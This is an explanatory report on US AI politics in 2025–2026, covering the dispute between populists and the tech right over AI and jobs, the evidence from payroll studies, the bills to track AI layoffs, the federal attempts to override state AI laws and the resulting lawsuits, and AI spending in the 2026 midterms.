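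His example of travel agents is less reassuring than he intended. Travel agency payrolls have halved since 2000, while average weekly pay in the industry rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average. But the pay figure covers only the agents who stayed. George inferred that the others had found work from the overall employment rate, which has barely changed after adjusting for ageing. That rate doesn't track what happened to travel agents in particular, or what they earned afterwards.

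David Sacks relied more on the limits of the technology. In June 2025 he told an Amazon conference in Washington that it was "very hard to replace a human job entirely" and easier to replace pieces of one (Struyk, *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*). He expected AI to make workers more productive, as earlier technologies had. In August he wrote that humans were still in charge and that fears of job loss were overhyped (Lichtenberg (2025), *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*). This was a reasonable description of AI in mid-2025, when people still had to prompt it and check its work at most steps, but the argument gets weaker as AI handles more steps alone.

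Andreessen said in March 2026 that many companies were using AI as a "silver bullet excuse" for layoffs they needed anyway because they had hired too many people (Angelo 2026, *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*). Andreessen has an obvious interest in saying so, but executives do have a reason to blame layoffs on AI rather than on their own bad planning.

JD Vance had tried to reconcile the camps before the dispute over jobs began. In February 2025, at an AI summit in Paris, he promised to "always center American workers in our AI policy" and said that AI would bring them higher wages. On March 18 he told a conference hosted by Andreessen's firm that he belonged to both tribes. He called cheap labour a crutch that had kept companies from innovating, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He argued that if companies could no longer move work abroad or bring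 in cheaper workers, they would invest in technology, and Americans would become more productive and earn more. This argument supported both the immigration limits and the technology that the two camps wanted.

Vance's argument works if AI is a tool that American workers use, but not if AI itself becomes the cheap labour, which is the populists' main fear. He used the example of cash machines, which people in the 1970s had expected to eliminate bank tellers. Banks kept hiring tellers for decades, but the number of tellers has fallen sharply since about 2010 as customers moved to online banking.

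### When cheaper work means more work

Both camps can be right about particular industries, because the effect on jobs depends on how customers respond to lower prices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law firm drafts 1,000 contracts a year and sells them for $1,000 each. Each contract takes ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours of work. AI then cuts the time per contract to five hours, and the firm halves its price to $500.

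| Contracts sold after the price cut | Hours of work needed | Change in hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5,000 | down 50 percent |
| 1,500 | 7,500 | down 25 percent |
| 2,000 | 10,000 | none |
| 3,000 | 15,000 | up 50 percent |

If each contract needs half the labour, sales have to double to keep total hours the same. Economists call the strength of customers' response to price the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is constant, halving the price multiplies sales by 2^ε, so total hours change by a factor of 2^(ε−1). Hours rise if ε is above 1 and fall if it is below 1.

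The example favours the tech right in one respect, because its price falls as fast as the labour. If wages are only half the cost of a contract, halving the labour cuts the total cost by a quarter, even if the AI is free. The price then falls to $750, but sales still have to double to keep total hours the same, which requires an elasticity of about 2.4. If the firm leaves its price at $1,000 and keeps the savings as profit, it sells no more contracts and needs half the hours.

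George conceded in a footnote that demand for some products runs out, since few households want a third car, but he thought it absurd to suppose that demand for thinking would run out too. He may be right about thinking in general, but companies buy specific kinds of work, and a company that needs 1,000 contracts may have no use for 2,000, however cheap they get.

The example is also unfair to Andreessen because it follows only one industry. Clients who save $500 on a contract can spend it elsewhere, and someone has to produce what they buy. For instance, demand for food did not grow nearly enough to keep a third of Americans on farms, but other industries hired them. That took most of a century, though, and machines could not do the new jobs. Miller objects that AI might do the new jobs as well.

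The lump of labour argument refutes the claim that automation must reduce the total number of jobs, but it doesn't show that enough new jobs will appear in time for the people who need them. In April 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, attributed the wider disagreement to different predictions about how fast AI will improve, how quickly companies can adopt it, and whether new jobs will appear fast enough, as Fortune (2026) reported. Economic history provides little evidence about how fast AI will improve.

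### What the payroll records show

The best-known American evidence is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a Stanford study first published in August 2025 and updated a year later. The three economists used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could plausibly do.

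Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell about 11 percent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Employment in the three least exposed groups grew about 10 percent. This left employment in the most exposed jobs 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate. The gap had been 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

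The 19 percent is a gap in young workers' employment between more and less exposed occupations, not the share who lost their jobs, and it can overstate the total loss. If a graduate who would have become a programmer becomes an electrician instead, employment falls in the exposed group and rises in the other, and both changes widen the gap even though the graduate has a job. Total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent over the period, and by about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

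Most of the gap came from companies hiring fewer young people, with little sign that more of them were leaving. It appeared mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where people use it more to assist their own work. One would expect this pattern if AI were the cause, but it doesn't prove that AI was.

Critics quickly proposed other causes. Economists at Google blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). This is plausible because technology companies had hired heavily when borrowing was cheap. But Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that the gap remained when they excluded technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so interest rates are unlikely to explain all of it.

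Other doubts are harder to dismiss. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledged in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the gap shrinks when they account for education. Exposed jobs often require a degree, so a slump in graduate hiring for any reason could look like an effect of AI. AI may also have caused the slump, since it is good at the written knowledge that universities teach. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample, which contains few small firms. The economists call their results descriptive and do not claim to have measured the effect of AI.

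In a March 2026 study, Anthropic's own economists found only a small, statistically insignificant difference in unemployment between workers in exposed occupations and workers whose jobs AI barely touches, according to Digital Applied (2026). They also found that the rate at which people aged 22 to 25 moved into exposed jobs had fallen 14 percent, though that result was only marginally significant. In July Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, although the company's chief executive had warned of a 20 percent rate (Fortune (2026)).

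The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The government's household survey classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never worked does not count as an unemployed programmer. A graduate who gives up on programming and takes a restaurant job counts as employed. Slower entry-level hiring can therefore leave the unemployment rate in exposed occupations almost unchanged.

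Bannon can fairly cite the Stanford data for his claim that young people are finding it harder to get started in office and technology jobs. Neither study shows mass unemployment, and neither supports Hawley's prediction about truckers, because both measure exposure to software that mainly handles text. The tech right can say that more than three years of widely available AI had not reduced total employment. George also wrote in May 2026 that entry-level jobs seemed to be recovering, partly because unemployment among young software engineers had returned to its trend. But the Stanford gap was still widening the next month, and unemployment can fall because people have found work in another field.

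None of this refutes Amodei's forecast, which runs until 2030. Total employment would look much the same today whether AI is going to have little effect or cause large losses later.

### The bill to count AI layoffs

Hawley turned his demand for reporting into a bill with Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, in November 2025. He said in the announcement that "experts project" unemployment of 10 to 20 percent, according to *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), from Warner's office. The phrase made Amodei's warning sound like an established forecast.

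The U.S. Senate's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) would require publicly traded companies and federal agencies to report to the Labor Department within 30 days of the end of each quarter. They would say how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining "substantially" because of AI, and how many vacated positions they had decided not to fill for that reason. The department would publish the results and decide which private companies also had to report. The bill would not restrict automation, and its text sets no penalty for failing to report.

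Companies would also have to judge their own motives. If Andreessen is right that executives blame AI for ordinary layoffs, the reports would overstate its effect, while a company worried about bad publicity could understate it. The bill counts an unfilled position only if someone held it during the previous quarter, so it would miss junior jobs that a company would once have added but never created. That is a serious omission, because the Stanford study suggests that weak hiring is the main problem.

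AIP's record of Hawley's AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act listed two Democratic co-sponsors, no Republican ones, and no action after the bill's introduction. Steven Horsford, a Democrat from Nevada, introduced a House version in June 2026.

A milder approach attracted more Republicans. Jim Banks of Indiana and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, proposed a bill to add questions about AI to federal surveys and make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff. Two other Republicans co-sponsored it. At a hearing that Banks chaired in July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the free-market Mercatus Center said the evidence on young workers looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). Ken Clark, who runs a workforce group in Indianapolis, worried less about mass unemployment than about people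 losing the early jobs in which they learn a career.

By late October, members of Congress were also introducing bills on retraining and benefits. CBS News reported in *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* that Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, wanted to extend unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped.

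## Later attempts to override state AI laws, November 2025 to December 2026

Less than five months after the Senate voted 99–1 against the ban on state AI laws, Republican leaders in the House tried to revive it. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, wanted to put the ban into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). Congress passes that act every year, so members often attach unrelated provisions to it.

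Trump had said nothing on the night of the Senate vote, but on November 18, 2025, he publicly backed the new attempt. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, warning that China would otherwise catch up. He also complained that some states were forcing diversity rules into AI models and producing "Woke AI". Supporters of the first ban had mostly talked about startups and China, and this complaint gave social conservatives their own reason to oppose the state laws.

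It didn't win over the populists. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called the ban "a subsidy to Big Tech" and said it would stop states from protecting children or limiting the power and water that data centres use. Hawley said the ban should stay out of the bill. The votes were also harder to get than in July because the NDAA, unlike the 2025 budget bill, could not pass the Senate by a simple majority. Republicans needed at least seven Democrats, and Democrat Brian Schatz of Hawaii was already calling the ban "a poison pill". Scalise gave up on adding it to the NDAA in early December and said Republicans would look for another bill.

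Marjorie Taylor Greene announced her resignation on November 21, while the effort was still under way. She wrote that she had disagreed with Trump in only a few areas, including H-1B visas and the bans on state AI laws. AI was a minor part of their quarrel, but with her departure the populists lost the House member who had most publicly regretted voting for the first ban.

### The December 2025 order

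With Congress unwilling to override state AI laws, Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. Sacks, Cruz and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stood beside him.

A president can't cancel a state law by executive order. The Constitution puts federal law above state law, but federal law here means statutes, treaties and the regulations that agencies issue under powers Congress gave them, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. An executive order only directs the federal government's own work. DeSantis had made the same point a few days before the signing.

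Trump told federal agencies to pressure the states. The attorney general had 30 days to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department had until March 11, 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, and states with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining BEAD broadband money. Other agencies were to consider making grants conditional on a state's promise not to enforce such laws. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when a state law that changes a model's "truthful outputs" conflicts with federal law.

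The order exempted state laws on child safety, data centres and the state's own use of AI, but only from the bill that Trump's advisers were to draft for Congress. The parts on lawsuits and grants contained no exemptions. The White House said it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But this was a promise about how it would use the order, and it could change its mind without amending the text.

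### Colorado and Minnesota

The attorney general created the task force on January 9, 2026, in a one-page Justice Department memo, *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's legal position was difficult. Trump had suggested arguing that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, but in 2023 the Supreme Court had upheld a California law on how farmers raise pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. He had also suggested arguing that state laws conflict with existing federal regulations, but there were few federal regulations on AI.

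Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, sued Colorado on April 9 over a 2024 law against "algorithmic discrimination", which would have required companies to prevent unfair outcomes from software used in decisions such as hiring and mortgage lending. On April 24 the Justice Department (2026) asked to join the suit, its first intervention against a state AI law. It made a different argument from the two above, that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection.

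A lender's software might approve applicants of one race less often without anyone intending it. According to this argument, the lender can prevent that only by looking at race and adjusting the software, so the state is in effect making companies treat people differently by race. The department said that Colorado's exemption for software designed to increase diversity showed that the state objected to only some kinds of discrimination. The exemption is probably the law's weaker point. The broader argument would have consequences well beyond AI, because federal employment law has restricted unintentional discrimination since the 1970s.

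No court has ruled on it. On April 27 a magistrate judge barred Colorado from penalising violations of its AI bias law until two weeks after a decision on xAI's request to block the law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Colorado's attorney general had joined xAI and the Justice Department in asking for a delay. xAI has until 28 days after the state finishes writing rules for the law or its replacement to file its request (US District Court for the District of Colorado, 2026).

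In May Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one. Companies will have to tell people when software helps make an important decision about them, explain an adverse decision within 30 days, and offer human review where that is commercially reasonable. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* noted that the new version drops many of the provisions xAI had attacked, which may make some or all of its claims moot.

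The administration can reasonably count this as a gain, but it's hard to say how much the lawsuit contributed. Businesses had attacked the 2024 law from the start, legislators had already delayed it, and Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, had supported the ten-year ban in Congress.

The Minnesota case put the administration in a more awkward position because it involved sexual images made without consent, which Blackburn and the Republican governors had talked about when they defended state laws in 2025. In August 2026 the state began enforcing a ban on AI tools that "nudify" pictures of people, with penalties of up to $500,000. xAI sued on free speech grounds, saying that its policies already forbade such images and that the law made a platform liable even if it neither knew about nor intended them. The Justice Department filed a statement on August 18. It took no position on whether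 the judge should block the law, but it argued that Minnesota went further than federal law and warned that heavy state rules could slow the industry, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026).

On September 4 Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law, finding "without hesitation" that the balance of interests favoured the state, Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported. He relied mainly on xAI's three-month delay in suing and on the lack of irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, so the ruling leaves the free speech question largely open. xAI has appealed.

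### Broadband money and the FTC

The threat to withhold money had even less effect. It applied to "non-deployment" funds, the part of BEAD left over once states have paid to build their networks. *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reported that about half of the program's money, or $21 billion, remained after the first round of proposals. Trump was asking the Commerce Department to impose on its own a condition much like the one Cruz had failed to get through the Senate.

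On September 30, the department was still withholding the leftover money from every state, and senators from both parties demanded overdue guidance on how states could spend it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). Because no state was getting the money, withholding it could hardly punish California in particular. Several Republicans wanted the funds released, including Deb Fischer of Nebraska, who hoped to spend some on farm technology. California accepted its main BEAD grant in November but disputed federal conditions on net neutrality and telephone companies' duty to serve everyone in their area (Neenan, 2026, *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*).

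In a proposed policy published in the summer, the FTC (2026) argued that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme, meaning that federal law displaces it even though Congress never said so. Colorado had already repealed the provision. Noah Kenney, an AI governance consultant, told Stateline's *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that the real effect was "signaling and pressure, not legal preemption". Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (2026) found hardly any argument for preemption in the policy, but an aggressive theory of the FTC's own power over AI models. If that reading is right, an order meant to free AI companies from state regulators may have left them with a more ambitious FTC.

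State legislators mostly kept pursuing AI laws. They introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and Republicans sponsored some of them, according to ABC News. Illinois legislators voted almost unanimously to make developers of the largest models hire independent auditors to check whether they follow their own safety policies. Asked about Trump's threat, the bill's sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said Illinois was "pretty independent."

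### A federal law to go with the override

Trump's order had called for a bill, which arrived in 2026 as a framework of recommendations to Congress. According to thevergetoday.pages.dev's *Trump new ai policy framework*, the White House wanted Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and wrote that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development" because it crosses state lines and affects national security. The White House also asked for federal laws on children, intellectual property and free speech.

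On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, with two more members from each party. Obernolte had warned in 2025 against preempting "something with nothing". The draft would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but leave states free to regulate how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

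In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish plans for handling "catastrophic risk", which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The plans would also have to cover how a company protects its models from theft, responds to safety incidents, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally escapes oversight. Fines could reach $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that the largest developers would also face audits twice a year.

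This override was much narrower than the 2025 ban because it would generally have left in place state rules on software for hiring or screening tenants. The dividing line is hard to draw, though. A state ban on chatbots holding sexual conversations with children looks like a rule about use, but a company may have to train its model differently to comply. Critics said the clause would reach further than its wording suggested.

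Trahan's office listed some laws that the bill would clearly override, including a California requirement that developers post summaries of their training data. It said that California, New York and Illinois laws on the most advanced models would be "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version. Brad Carson, who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stricter AI rules, answered that the bill would stop states from adding protections if the federal ones proved too weak.

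House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, Tech Times reported. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* found opposition from industry, civil society and labour, but called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action. Safety groups wanted the duties without the override of state laws. Republican leaders had little reason to accept the duties while Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies. By mid-September no AI safety bill had a critical mass of support, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026).

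In the Senate, Thune was working on a separate bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. It was the most likely route to legislation that year, but *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that the two sides disagreed over how far it should go. Cantwell opposed a light approach and said she would not override state laws for a weak federal standard.

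### The "hoax" and the assembly

By September 2026 the quarrel over who should regulate AI had widened to include how dangerous it was. That month people inside the industry warned publicly that the most advanced models threatened national security and perhaps human survival. Trump called the alarm a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous" power over the companies. Mike Johnson, the House speaker, said that companies could police themselves and that halting AI development would hand China the lead.

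Some Republicans cautiously disagreed. Thom Tillis, who had cast the only vote to keep the 2025 ban, rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules. Trump's record was also less dismissive than his posts, since in June he had signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new advanced models.

On September 15 Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly, a Washington event organised by the Future of Life Institute. Both attacked the power of technology companies, and Bannon said Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore". But Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI, while Bannon wanted to cut China off from American chips and technology entirely, according to Curi (2026), in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

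This was a serious difference, because the tech right's main argument against regulation is the fear of losing to China. Under Sanders's treaty, both countries would slow down, but the United States would have to trust Beijing to keep its word. Bannon's embargo would hold China back so that the United States could regulate at home without losing to it. That would require stopping smuggling and reversing the looser chip policy that Sacks had overseen.

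Josh Hawley did more than either of them to turn the alarm into legislation. His bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test advanced models for dangers including loss of human control. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted to "put a little more process around it". At a hearing on rogue AI around the end of September, he also called for companies to be liable when their models cause harm, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026), which summarised a Politico report.

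Testing might catch a dangerous model before its release, but only if the government knows what to look for. Liability applies after a model causes harm, but it gives a company, which knows its models best, a reason to look for dangers itself. It works poorly for the largest disasters because a company can't pay more in damages than it owns. Hawley's two proposals therefore make more sense together than either does alone. They also put him closer to many Democrats than to Johnson, who still wanted a voluntary system.

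### The midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and flipped more than 40 House seats. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide from the Democratic-leaning Higher Ground Institute, has the fullest count of AI money in the campaign. It puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million as of November 6. Groups aligned with the tech right spent $27.9 million of this, and groups that wanted stricter rules spent $44.4 million.

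Leading the Future, the main tech right network, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. According to Gage, it lost all three competitive general-election races it entered: a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. Most of its winners held safe seats. Gage's account slightly overstates the losses, because the network also backed Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat who beat a Republican supported by a safety group. The network finished with more than $20 million unspent.

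Anthropic gave $40 million to the organisation behind the main safety network, Public First, which supported candidates in both parties. Gage lists four winning Democrats, including Scott Wiener, who wrote the California safety bill that Musk endorsed in 2024. Of the five Republicans she names, only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won.

Two other groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, campaigned against candidates they considered too close to the industry. Gage credits them with eleven wins out of eleven, but that counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups targeted him. Nine of the ten candidates they opposed were Republicans, in a very bad year for the party.

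These results are very weak evidence of which side's message worked. Party predicts the outcomes far better than AI policy does, since Republicans backed by Andreessen's network and Republicans backed by Anthropic's both tended to lose. The newsletter Transformer concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. The elections were also a poor test of the national populists, who had no AI super PAC of their own. The groups that Gage calls "AI populists" relied on technology workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors.

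The local votes on data centres are better evidence of what the public wanted. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures across ten states, and nearly half of those were in Ohio. A voter could oppose a data centre without voting for a Democrat, so the national wave explains less of this result. But people who vote against a data centre may be thinking about noise, water or electricity bills and have no view on who should regulate AI models. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews joined the two issues by calling her opponent "Data Center Darline". She beat Darline Graham even though Leading the Future spent $3.2 million supporting Graham according to federal filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports.

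### Where preemption stands

As of early December 2026, no federal law broadly overrides state AI laws. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Trump can veto what they pass, so a national standard will need support from both. Cantwell, who is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee, has not ruled out an override if the federal rules are strong enough. A deal would probably look like Obernolte and Trahan's draft with stricter requirements for developers, and the tech right would have to accept more regulation than its allies in Congress would consider in June. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thought the midterms could bring a federal standard but would not end the patchwork of state laws.

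Until then the states can keep enforcing their laws unless a court stops them. Minnesota's ban remains in force during xAI's appeal, and Colorado's replacement law takes effect on January 1, 2027, a few days before the new Congress meets.
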